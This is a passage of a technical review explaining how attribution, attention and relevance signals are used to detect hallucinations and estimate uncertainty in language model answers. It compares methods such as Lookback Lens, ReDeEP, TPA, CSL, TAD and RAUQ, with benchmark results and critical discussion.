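Removing the question's most influential words can lead the model to a better answer if those words were misleading, but mostly leaves it undecided if they were a good clue. In one example, the model preferred Peter Higgs to the correct answer, Stephen Hawking, by 0.67. Removing "received an honorary doctorate" made it prefer Hawking by 0.33. In another, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing the most influential phrase, which mentioned the Canada Gairdner award, left the two candidates almost tied.

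The detector turns this into a score as follows:

1. Take the model's answer and an alternative answer, and compute the difference between their average log-probabilities per token.
2. Divide the prompt into pairs of adjacent words. Neutralise each pair in turn and record how the difference changes.
3. Delete the pair with the largest effect from the prompt, then repeat the test on the remaining words.
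4. Combine the five largest effects from each round with compressed hidden states, and use a logistic regression to predict whether the original answer was correct.

Testing every pair of words requires the model to process many altered prompts, so Tong and colleagues use signals that take less compute to choose which pairs to test. One version uses attention from the answer to the prompt. It divides the prompt into 12 blocks, keeps the six that receive the most attention or show the largest differences between the two answers, and tests only the pairs in those blocks. The other version uses gradients to estimate how much neutralising each token would matter. It ranks the sentences by these estimates and keeps enough of them to cover 75% of the estimated effect, up to 60% of the pairs. Both versions repeat the selection after the deletion.

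These are AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B. DROP asks questions about a passage that often involve counting or arithmetic.

| Method | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Pairs chosen by attention | 0.906 | 0.797 | 0.946 | 0.743 | 0.915 |
| Pairs chosen by gradients | 0.905 | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.743 | 0.915 |
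| Probe on a middle layer | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

Choosing the pairs lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 and avoided 36% to 47% of the altered prompts. The detector did much better than the other methods except on the GSM8K maths problems, where the middle-layer probe and SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement between sampled answers, both did better. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.790 there. Tong and colleagues suggest that mistakes in maths often arise over several steps of calculation, so no single word is responsible. A fact-checking model that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987 on all of ScientistQA, so checking the evidence directly is better when it is available.

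The table doesn't show how much of this success comes from removing words. Of the detector's 127 inputs, 80 are compressed hidden states, some of them from the unaltered prompt. On the ScientistQA questions where the facts were known, hidden states from the unaltered prompt alone reached 0.894 for Llama, and adding the changes caused by neutralising words raised this to 0.910. The gain was similar for Mistral 7B, from 0.807 to 0.825, but much larger for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.762 to 0.853.

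Removing words helped more when the detector was tested on subjects it hadn't been trained on. When Tong and colleagues trained it on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, removing words raised the AUROC by 0.04 for Llama, 0.14 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen. The full detector reached 0.931, 0.850 and 0.848 on these subjects. The detector did worse when the task changed, and the Llama version trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.709 on DROP.

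The method also has an advantage over ordinary probes because it uses an alternative answer. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, each question comes with one right and one wrong candidate, so judging the model's choice means deciding which of the two is right. For GSM8K and DROP, a language model writes the alternative. Tong and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the model's own answer. For Llama, its AUROC was lower by 0.036 on ScientistQA, 0.069 on TriviaQA and 0.046 on DROP, but slightly higher on GSM8K. The loss was larger for Qwen, whose AUROC on DROP fell from 0.907 to 0.728. The results without the alternative are a better guide to performance on open-ended questions, where nobody supplies a second candidate.

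The results also don't fully fit the explanation. Tong and colleagues sorted the errors by apparent cause, using separate questions to test what the model knew and repeated answers to see whether it made the same mistake. The detector is designed to find errors caused by distraction by the wording. These made up 57% of errors on the ScientistQA questions where the facts were known, but only 11% on TriviaQA, where the detector did best, and 47% on GSM8K, where it did worst. Tong and colleagues caution that the categories aren't strictly comparable across datasets. Still, the detector probably also picks up other signs of error, perhaps through the hidden states.

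### Do attributions reflect the model's computation?

An attribution from any of these methods may not show what the model relied on. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They say much of this disagreement comes from the assumptions behind each method, such as the choice of baseline or what it means for a token to be absent. The product example shows that two methods can disagree even when neither is wrong.

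A common way to test an attribution method is to remove the tokens it ranks highest and see how much the output changes. Liu and colleagues did this for six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. On passages whose last word depends on earlier context, the combined score for Llama 3.2 1B was 1.28 for gradient times input and 1.19 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.26 for random tokens. Gradient methods outperformed random removal for every model, on these passages and on translation.

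*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used a stricter test of attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Earlier tests kept or removed each token with a probability equal to its attribution, which favoured methods that gave high scores to many tokens. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words.

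With this correction, no method was clearly best at finding words that were enough to preserve the model's output. Most beat random scores only when they kept more than about half of the input. In the opposite test, which removed the high-scoring words, for each model three of the seven established methods did no better on average than random scores. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order.

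These findings are compatible because gradients seem to identify some of the words that matter most, but the scores for the rest of the input are less reliable. This is a particular problem for attribution entropy, which depends on every token's share of the total attribution. Methods that use only the few most influential words should be less affected.

Liu and colleagues also attribute the model's confidence, rather than its prediction of a particular token, to the input tokens. For a fixed direction of the final hidden state, the logits are proportional to its length, so a longer vector gives a more sharply peaked distribution. The gradient of this length shows which input tokens affect the model's confidence, and in their tests it identified influential tokens about as well as the best methods. They leave hallucination for later work, so it isn't known whether these attributions can predict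 errors.

A classifier can make good predictions from attributions that are only partly accurate, as long as they differ between right and wrong answers. Claiming that a particular word caused an error requires stronger evidence, and Tong and colleagues provide some. They selected 91 wrong answers where one phrase favoured the wrong candidate and another favoured the right one, then had the model answer again ten times. It named the right candidate 38% of the time with the original prompt, 52% after they neutralised the phrase favouring the wrong candidate, and 15% after they neutralised the phrase favouring the right one. Neutralising random words instead of the misleading phrase left the rate at 38%. These questions had unusually clear conflicts between clues, so the effect is probably smaller for most errors.

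## How do attributions show that an answer is not based on the supplied text?

Many systems give a language model a document along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool finds passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model should answer from them. Sometimes it instead invents a detail or repeats something from its training that contradicts the passages. A low contribution from the supplied text is a warning sign of such an error. Attributions are easier to use here than when the model is given a question alone, because the developer knows in advance that the answer should be based on that text.

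The idea comes from machine translation, where the source sentence should account for the content of the output. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) used relevance propagation to measure how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the words the model had already generated. A fluent translation unrelated to its source must draw on something else, often those earlier words. Researchers therefore came to treat a contribution from the source that is low, or spread thinly across the source sentence, as a sign of invented output.

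### Looking back at the document

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use nothing but attention weights. For each attention head and each new token, they compute

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average weight on a token of the supplied text, and A(new) is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. Suppose the supplied text has 100 tokens and the answer has 10. A head that puts 0.6 of its weight on the text and 0.4 on the answer has averages of 0.006 and 0.04, so its ratio is 0.13. A head that puts 0.9 on the text and 0.1 on the answer has a ratio of 0.47.

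Because the formula averages attention per token, a head that spreads its weight evenly over all 110 tokens scores 0.5, and a head can have a low ratio even when most of its weight is on the document. The ratio also changes with the length of the answer. After 50 answer tokens, the same split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.43 instead of 0.13. The first answer token has no earlier answer tokens to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), which uses the ratio as a feature, sets A(new) to zero there, which makes the ratio 1. A classifier could therefore learn from a token's position as well as from whether the document supports it.

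Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues average them over a stretch of the answer and train a logistic regression to predict whether the document supports it. For labels, GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied passages. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained errors. The table gives AUROC on data like the training data, first for stretches that GPT-4o had marked out and then for windows of eight tokens:

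| Input | Answers, marked stretches | Summaries, marked stretches | Answers, windows | Summaries, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.853 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 of 32 | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.973 | 0.952 |

The windows are more realistic because a deployed detector doesn't know where an error begins. Hidden states did much better on them here, but fell behind the lookback ratios when the task changed.

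The classifier's weights show that a lower lookback ratio, meaning less attention to the document, went with an unsupported answer for some heads and a supported answer for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group keeps the answer consistent with itself, so these heads should attend to what the model has already written. Both kinds of head seem to matter. When the researchers trained the classifier on answers and tested it on summaries, it reached an AUROC of 0.853 with all the heads, 0.754 with only the 100 that had the most positive weights, and 0.744 with only the 100 that had the most negative weights.

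They also used the classifier to steer the model. At each step, Llama 2 7B generated eight candidate continuations of eight tokens, and the system kept the one with the highest score. On XSum, a set of news articles the classifier had not been trained on, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Steering with classifiers on hidden states gave no improvement.

### When the model attends to the right passage and still gets it wrong

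*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) found a problem with relying on attention alone. It examined responses from Llama 2 7B in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked content that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases, the passage that received the most attention contained the relevant information. GPT-4o judged whether it did, and the test covered only one model, but the result suggests that the model more often loses information after attending to it than fails to attend to it.

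ReDeEP therefore measures whether the information reaches the output, and separately how much the model adds from knowledge stored in its weights. The first measure, the external context score, takes three steps for each attention head and answer token:

1. Find the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
2. Average their hidden states at the last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's own hidden state at the last layer.

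A head can attend to the right date and still score low if the model then writes something unrelated.

The second measure, the parametric knowledge score, is calculated from the feed-forward updates, where earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge. Sun and colleagues take the hidden state just before and after such an update and use a technique called the logit lens to convert each into output probabilities, as if the model ended at that point. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how far each lies from their average. The score is 0 if the update leaves the probabilities unchanged. If there are only two possible tokens and the update moves their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.10.

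The detector combines the two:

hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

Here α and β are positive weights from a regression. The first sum covers later feed-forward layers whose scores correlate with hallucination. The second covers "copying heads", which tend to make the model repeat the tokens they attend to.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average external context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores for hallucinated responses.

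To test for a causal link, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the updates of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. So these parts help to produce truthful responses, or can disrupt them. The tests don't show whether they cause the hallucinations that occur when the model is unaltered.

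A second version of ReDeEP compares whole passages and usually does better. For each passage of the answer, it finds the document passage that receives the most attention, then uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the two passages are. Some of its information therefore comes from outside the model that wrote the answer.

### Dividing a token's probability among its sources

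In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer can come from more sources than the document and the feed-forward layers. They divide each answer token's probability among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier answer tokens, the token at the current position, the feed-forward layers, the starting vector, and the normalisation that rescales the last hidden state before the model computes its logits.

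The method applies something like the logit lens after every addition to the hidden state, and credits each addition with the change in the token's probability. Imagine a model with one layer:

| Stage | Probability of the token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After attention | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| After the feed-forward update | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| After the final normalisation | 0.91 | 0.40 |

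The contributions always add up to the final probability, because each stage starts where the last one stopped. TPA splits attention's 0.30 among the heads, giving more to those that raise the token's logit more, and then splits each head's share according to that head's attention weights. If there were only one head, with half of its weight on the retrieved text, that text would receive 0.15.

The total is exact, but the split within attention is an approximation. The formula for dividing credit among heads uses exponentials, which are always positive, so when attention as a whole raises the token's probability, even a head that lowered it gets some credit. The last step also uses attention weight as a measure of contribution, though it often isn't one.

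A large contribution from the feed-forward layers is normal for a word like "of" but suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore average each of the seven contributions separately for 18 parts of speech, much as Ye and Durrett did with their attributions. This gives 126 numbers per response, and they train an ensemble of decision trees on these numbers from labelled responses.

The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth for TPA and six of the methods that Lu and colleagues compare it with:

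| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | 0.787 | 0.868 | 0.821 |
| NoVo (lengths of selected attention heads' outputs) | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| ReDeEP, passage version | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| EigenScore | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.650 |

TPA did clearly better than ReDeEP and the two hidden-state probes on all three models, but its lead over NoVo was small and disappeared on Llama 3 8B. On the newer Qwen3 8B, TPA scored 0.824 and NoVo 0.792.

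For a second dataset of 100 Dolly responses, Lu and colleagues appear to have listed Pearson correlations from Sun and colleagues' results as AUROCs for ReDeEP and several other methods. One of these figures is negative, which is impossible for AUROC. Sun and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.795, 0.842 and 0.735 for ReDeEP on the three Llama models. TPA scored 0.713, 0.816 and 0.761 on the same models. ReDeEP therefore scored higher on two of the three, but with so few responses the differences could easily be due to chance.

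Some of TPA's signals fit the original idea. In Llama 2 7B, a response was more likely to be hallucinated if the retrieved text contributed little to its nouns. Other signals are harder to explain. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a sound response in Llama 2 13B, so a developer couldn't expect a handwritten rule based on this signal to hold for another model.

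### Summarising relevance without losing the signal

Layer-wise relevance propagation traces each output back through the whole network, so it doesn't treat attention as a measure of contribution. *LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) applies it to every answer token, producing a table of relevance scores with a row for each answer token and a column for each document token. It is difficult to turn these thousands of scores into a single judgment about whether the answer is based on the document.

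The simplest test averages the relevance scores and flags the answer if the average is low. Sound answers had higher relevance overall, but the best reported threshold was only 60% accurate for Llama 7B and 59% for Llama 13B. Since 60% of the Llama 13B answers were sound, passing every answer would have done just as well. Classifiers that used a longer summary of the scores reached 69% and 70%.

A second variant of LRP4RAG uses relevance to choose evidence for a language model to check:

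1. Rank the document's sentences by average relevance and keep the top 20%.
2. Ask the model which sentences matter most for the answer.
3. Ask it whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer.

This raised accuracy to 73% and 72%. The difference was larger on 2,000 Dolly responses from Qwen2.5 3B, where the language-model variant was 77% accurate and the best relevance classifier 64%. About 63% of those responses were sound, so the classifier did little better than labeling every response sound. Relevance was still useful for choosing sentences, since accuracy fell from 77.2% to 71.5% without the check of the answer against the high-relevance sentences.

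Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, offer an explanation for the weak classifiers. They describe LRP4RAG as summarising the scores by their maximum and average over the answer tokens, and argue that both lose the signal. Suppose only one of an answer's ten tokens, a year, depends on the document. If the year in the document has a relevance of 0.8 for that token and 0.05 for each of the other nine, its average is 0.125, which hardly stands out. Its maximum is 0.8, but a comma in the document that strongly influenced a single "the" in the answer could have a maximum just as high.

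The researchers separate substantive tokens, such as "preheated oven", from linking tokens, such as "which". In their examples, linking tokens depend mostly on nearby words in the answer, while substantive tokens also depend on the document. They propose that a model hallucinates when it produces a substantive token in the way it would normally produce a linking one. Their method builds a graph of which pieces of text each part of the answer depends on:

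1. Split the document and the answer into fragments, roughly a sentence or line each.
2. Mark the nouns, verbs, negations and names in every fragment as substantive.
3. For each answer fragment, average the relevance scores of its substantive tokens only.
4. Score every earlier fragment by the highest relevance of any substantive token in it, and link the answer fragment to those with the highest scores.
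5. Give the linked fragments and the answer fragment to AlignScore, a small model that the researchers fine-tune to judge whether the answer fragment is sound.
6. Flag the whole answer if the share of unsound fragments passes a threshold.

The method still uses an average and a maximum, but it removes linking words first. It averages over the answer's tokens and takes the maximum over the document's tokens, because a long fragment of the document might contain only one word that matters.

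Both papers report F1, which combines precision (here, the share of passed answers that are sound) with recall (the share of sound answers that pass). The graph method scored 76.6 for Llama 7B and 81.8 for Llama 13B, compared with 73.5 and 75.9 for the language-model variant of LRP4RAG. These scores are less impressive than they look, because passing every answer in the full Llama 13B dataset would give an F1 of 74.7.

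It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the attributions. AlignScore reads the text of the fragments and could find many contradictions without the attributions, and the main comparison doesn't include a version that reads the whole document. In a test of the graph itself on 100 samples, removing fragments in order of relevance changed the model's output more than removing them at random, so the links reflect something about what the model used.

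### Supported answers and correct answers

Even a perfect measure of the document's contribution would not show whether an answer is correct. Sun et al. and Lu et al. both assume that the document is accurate and relevant. If the document gives the wrong date and the model copies it, the answer is wrong even though the document's contribution is high.

A model can also use an accurate document badly. Hu, He and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about schools in California incorrectly, even though the high-relevance text included the two oldest schools. In another case, Qwen2.5 3B was asked what a bird called the Mauritius fody looks like and replied mainly that it is endangered. The document supports that statement, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

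An answer can also be correct without support from the document. One RAGTruth response explained how to make sesame milk by grinding the seeds and mixing them with liquid. The annotator noted that this might be correct but labelled it a hallucination because the passages didn't give the method. That label suits a customer-support system that may only repeat approved documents, but it would mark a useful answer as an error for someone who just wants to make sesame milk.

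A model can still use the document when it already knows the answer. Sun and colleagues looked at truthful responses to questions that Llama 2 7B could also answer without the retrieved text. In these responses, its copying heads had higher external context scores and its feed-forward layers added less stored knowledge than in hallucinated responses. False alarms on correct answers from memory may therefore be less common than the definition suggests, at least when the document and the model's knowledge agree.

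## How can attention and relevance decide which answer tokens count?

Often only one or two tokens in an answer state the fact the user wants. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and replies "It is Canberra", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95 for the three words. The first probability is low only because the model could have begun with "The" or "Canberra" instead. Length-normalised sequence probability counts every token equally and gives 0.64, the cube root of the product of the three probabilities. An unusual opening therefore lowers the score as much as uncertainty about the city would.

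A weighted sequence likelihood gives each token *i* a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1:

confidence = exp(Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ)

Equal weights give 0.64 again, while weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give 0.89. If the probabilities were in reverse order, so that the model was unsure about "Canberra", equal weights would still give 0.64, but the unequal weights would give 0.34. Choosing the weights is hard because we don't know in advance which tokens contain the answer.

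### Removing one token at a time

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, delete each token in turn and measure how much the meaning changes. A separate, smaller language model rates the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 1:

relevance = 1 − similarity(question and answer, question and answer without the token)

In the paper's example, the question asks for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the model answers "density of an object". Suppose deleting "density" lowers the similarity to 0.40, deleting "object" lowers it to 0.90, and deleting "of" or "an" lowers it to 0.95. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives relevances of 0.60 for "density", 0.10 for "object" and 0.05 for each of the others. Dividing these by their total gives weights of about 0.75, 0.13 and 0.06. The method, TokenSAR, multiplies each token's negative log-probability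 by its weight and adds up the results.

Duan and colleagues examined OPT-13b's answers to questions about supplied passages and found that most tokens had low relevance, but together those tokens accounted for most of the measured uncertainty. Reweighting tokens by relevance helped only a little. Across four chat models and two datasets, TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for unnormalised probability and 0.644 for length-normalised probability. A different part of the method, which raises an answer's confidence when other sampled answers resemble it, reached 0.727 without any token weights.

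Removing tokens also has practical problems, described in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024). It takes one similarity comparison per token, so a long answer needs many. Many tokens are pieces of words, so deleting one can leave a non-word that the similarity model handles poorly.

They also object that the method ignores context. In the answer "On July 20, 1969, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon", the date is redundant if the question was what Neil Armstrong did on that day, but it is the whole answer if the question was when he landed. The objection is overstated, because Duan and colleagues include the question in both texts they compare. Still, a general similarity score doesn't measure whether the answer responds to the question, and deleting the date would change the sentence's meaning whichever question was asked.

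### Weights from the model's own attention

Lin and colleagues take the weights from the language model itself. Their method, contextualized sequence likelihood (CSL), has five steps:

1. Have the model answer the question, and save the log-probability of each answer token.
2. Put the question and answer into a new prompt that tells the model to decide whether the answer is correct and reply Y or N. The prompt includes examples, such as rejecting "Harry practices witchcraft" as an answer to "How old is Harry?"
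3. Ignore the model's verdict. For each attention head, record how much attention the prompt's last token pays to each answer token, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Average the weights from ten selected heads.
5. Use the averages to weight the log-probabilities from step 1.

The second prompt makes the weights depend on the question. When the researchers paired the Moon landing answer with questions about when, who and what, attention in Mistral 7B shifted towards the matching part of the answer.

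Llama 2 13B has 1,600 attention heads, and many of them probably do unrelated work, such as keeping the grammar correct. Lin and colleagues choose the ten heads using a validation set of 1,000 labelled questions. They calculate a confidence score from each head's attention weights alone, measure the score's AUROC on those questions and keep the ten best heads. They use the validation set only for this choice and don't train a classifier. The token weights for a new answer come from the model's attention to that answer.

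A variant skips the second prompt and uses the attention from the point where the model has just finished its answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B:

| Method | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.886 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.882 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| TokenSAR | 0.882 | 0.720 | 0.730 |
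| CSL | 0.901 | 0.728 | 0.761 |
| CSL without the second prompt | 0.899 | 0.730 | 0.755 |

CSL improved on length-normalised probability by 0.01 to 0.04. Replacing the sequence probability inside semantic entropy with CSL raised that method's average on Natural Questions from 0.759 to 0.782.

Other ways of choosing the heads work less well. Using only the best head still beats equal weights, but the researchers suspect that noise in a small validation set affects which head is chosen. Results peaked at around ten heads. Averaging all the heads also beats equal weights if the model has seen the second prompt, but does significantly worse than equal weights if it hasn't.

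Lin and colleagues also chose heads using labels from CoQA and tested them on the other two datasets. CSL averaged 0.891 on TriviaQA, keeping about half of its gain over length-normalised probability, and 0.736 on Natural Questions, keeping less than 40%. The variant without the second prompt kept almost none of its gain. It therefore seems that the prompt makes many heads somewhat useful, and that choosing among them with labels identifies the best ones for a particular kind of question.

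### Keeping only a few tokens

Some methods select a few tokens and ignore the rest. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) has the model quote the shortest part of its answer that represents its certainty about the core claim. This method needs no attention weights, but it depends on the model quoting the right words.

In a chain of reasoning, the tokens that matter may come long before the final answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes UQAC, a method that follows attention backwards from the answer to find the reasoning tokens it relied on, then multiplies their probabilities. According to the paper, it isn't clear whether the probabilities are useful, or how much the number of selected tokens matters. A product of fifty probabilities is usually much smaller than a product of ten, so the score may partly measure how many tokens the method selected.

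For code, the lowest probability of any token may be enough to estimate confidence. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores for bug fixes, security patches and responses to code review in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*. One score gave more weight to uncertain tokens that received a lot of attention from later tokens, in order to discount low probabilities caused by rare but correct wording. The lowest token probability worked better across all three tasks and 14 models. This makes sense for code because one wrong token can break a program. It would be a poor rule for "It is Canberra", where the lowest probability belongs to "It" rather than "Canberra".

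### Carrying doubt forward

A weighted likelihood still assumes that each token's probability is reliable. The model calculates that probability by taking everything it has written so far as given, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer look certain. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States, the model began with "Spanish", a wrong answer with a low probability, then repeated the wording of the question with high probabilities. A score based on these probabilities put the uncertainty at only 0.06.

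To explain what is missing, they imagine a model whose tokens are each simply true or false, with each token depending only on the one before:

P(token true) = P(true | previous true) × P(previous true) + P(true | previous false) × P(previous false)

Suppose the first token has a 0.30 chance of being true. The second has a 0.95 chance if the first is true and a 0.10 chance if it is false, so its overall chance is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70, or about 0.36. The model provides the 0.95 but not the 0.10, and in a real model each token depends on many earlier ones.

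Trainable attention-based dependency (TAD) learns this relationship from data. A linear regression predicts a confidence score for each token from four kinds of input:

- the token's probability
- the probabilities of the preceding tokens, usually ten
- the attention weights from the token to those preceding tokens, in every layer and head
- the confidence scores already calculated for those preceding tokens

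Each token's training target is the quality of the whole answer, such as its accuracy or its AlignScore against a reference answer. These targets are crude because a harmless "the" in a wrong answer gets the same low target as the mistake.

The last of these inputs, the confidence scores for earlier tokens, doesn't exist until a regression has been trained to calculate it. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore train a first regression that uses only probabilities. Its predictions then serve as the earlier tokens' scores when they train a second regression, which also uses attention. Using the true quality scores instead would probably fail, because every token in an answer has the same target and the regression could copy it. Their tests showed that the second round of training was essential.

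For a new answer, the first token's score is its probability. The regression then scores the remaining tokens in order, and the answer's uncertainty is 1 minus the average score. For the "Spanish" answer, the uncertainty was 0.75.

The researchers tested TAD on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The paper's introduction mentions nine datasets, but the results cover eleven, including summarisation, translation and several kinds of question answering. TAD had the best average rank of 22 methods on all three models. These are average prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, considering only thresholds that reject up to half of the answers:

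| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| TAD | 0.545 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.499 |
| Relative distance plus probability | 0.481 |
| Sequence probability | 0.336 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.308 |
| Duan and colleagues' full method | 0.258 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.212 |

Most of TAD's advantage came from attention. Adding the probabilities and the earlier tokens' scores gave small but consistent gains.

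### Finding useful heads without labels

The attention weights also contain a pattern simple enough to use without training. A few heads usually attend strongly to the token just before the current one, and this attention drops when the model makes a factual mistake. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an answer about what King Henry holds in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 had attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, but its attention fell sharply at that word.

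The pattern also appears on average when they compare correct and incorrect answers, but averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hides it. They suggest that a model making something up relies on general expectations about the topic instead of the immediate context, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern.

Their method, recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification (RAUQ), works as follows:

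1. In each layer in the middle third of the model, find the head that pays the most attention to the preceding token, averaged over the answer.
2. Set the first token's confidence to its probability. For each later token, combine its probability p with the previous token's confidence, where *a* is the selected head's attention to the previous token:

   cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

3. Average −ln c over the tokens to get an uncertainty score for the layer.
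4. Take the highest score from any of these layers.

For base models, α is 0.2. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, and the attention is 0.8 each time, their confidences are 0.95, 0.79 and 0.69. Reducing the attention to 0.2 at the last token lowers its confidence to 0.32. A low probability for the first token also lowers the confidence of later tokens. If that probability is 0.30 and the attention is 0.8 each time, the confidences are 0.30, 0.37 and 0.43.

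These last probabilities are the ones from "It is Canberra". CSL is designed to give "It" little weight, whereas in RAUQ the uncertainty about "It" lowers the confidence in "Canberra". That would be right for "Spanish", where the first word committed the model to a wrong answer, but not for a harmless choice of opening. TAD could in principle learn to distinguish the two cases, but RAUQ's fixed formula can do so only if the selected head's attention differs between them.

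Choosing the heads requires no labels because the choice depends only on attention within the answer being scored. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried fixing one head per layer using 100 validation examples per task, which gave an average prediction rejection ratio of 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the label-free choice. In 11 of the 13 layers used in Llama 3.1 8B, the label-free method most often chose the same head for translation as for questions about a passage. CSL gains more from labels, probably because it has no equally simple way to tell which heads are useful.

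The researchers tuned α on a small set of examples for Llama 3.1 8B, separate from the test tasks, and then used the same value for the other base models. For instruction-tuned models, they changed α to 0.9, which gives attention much less influence, and replaced the token's probability with a score based on token entropy. RAUQ averaged 0.379 on two instruction-tuned models, only slightly better than the 0.365 for token entropy alone.

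These are average prediction rejection ratios over twelve datasets for four base models:

| Model | Length-normalised probability | Semantic entropy | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.413 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.385 | 0.257 | 0.422 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.335 |

RAUQ had the best average on every model, but its lead over length-normalised probability almost disappeared on Qwen2.5 7B. Its lead in AUROC averaged only 0.006 over the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the attention weights from the formula lowered the average from 0.413 to 0.330, and removing the previous token's confidence lowered it to 0.388. Most of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as reliable on TruthfulQA repeated common misconceptions.

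### RAUQ against trained methods

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with trained detectors on ten datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each detector first on the task being tested, then on the other nine datasets. The figures are again average prediction rejection ratios:

| Method | Trained on the same task | Trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.495 | 0.166 |
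| Relative distance plus probability | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| RAUQ (no training) | 0.432 | 0.432 |

TAD was clearly better than RAUQ when it had labelled examples from the right task. Without such examples, RAUQ and length-normalised probability were both far better than any of the trained methods. Length-normalised probability averaged 0.385 over the same ten datasets.

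The comparison isn't entirely like for like. The same-task scores for the trained methods are identical to those in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, but the two papers probably used different settings for length-normalised probability, a simpler method. They report scores of 0.076 and 0.431 for it with Llama 3.1 8B on CNN/DailyMail. RAUQ's score on that dataset is 0.452 in the main results but 0.16 to 0.19 in some of the paper's other tests. Using the lower scores would reduce its ten-dataset average to about 0.40, which wouldn't change the overall result.

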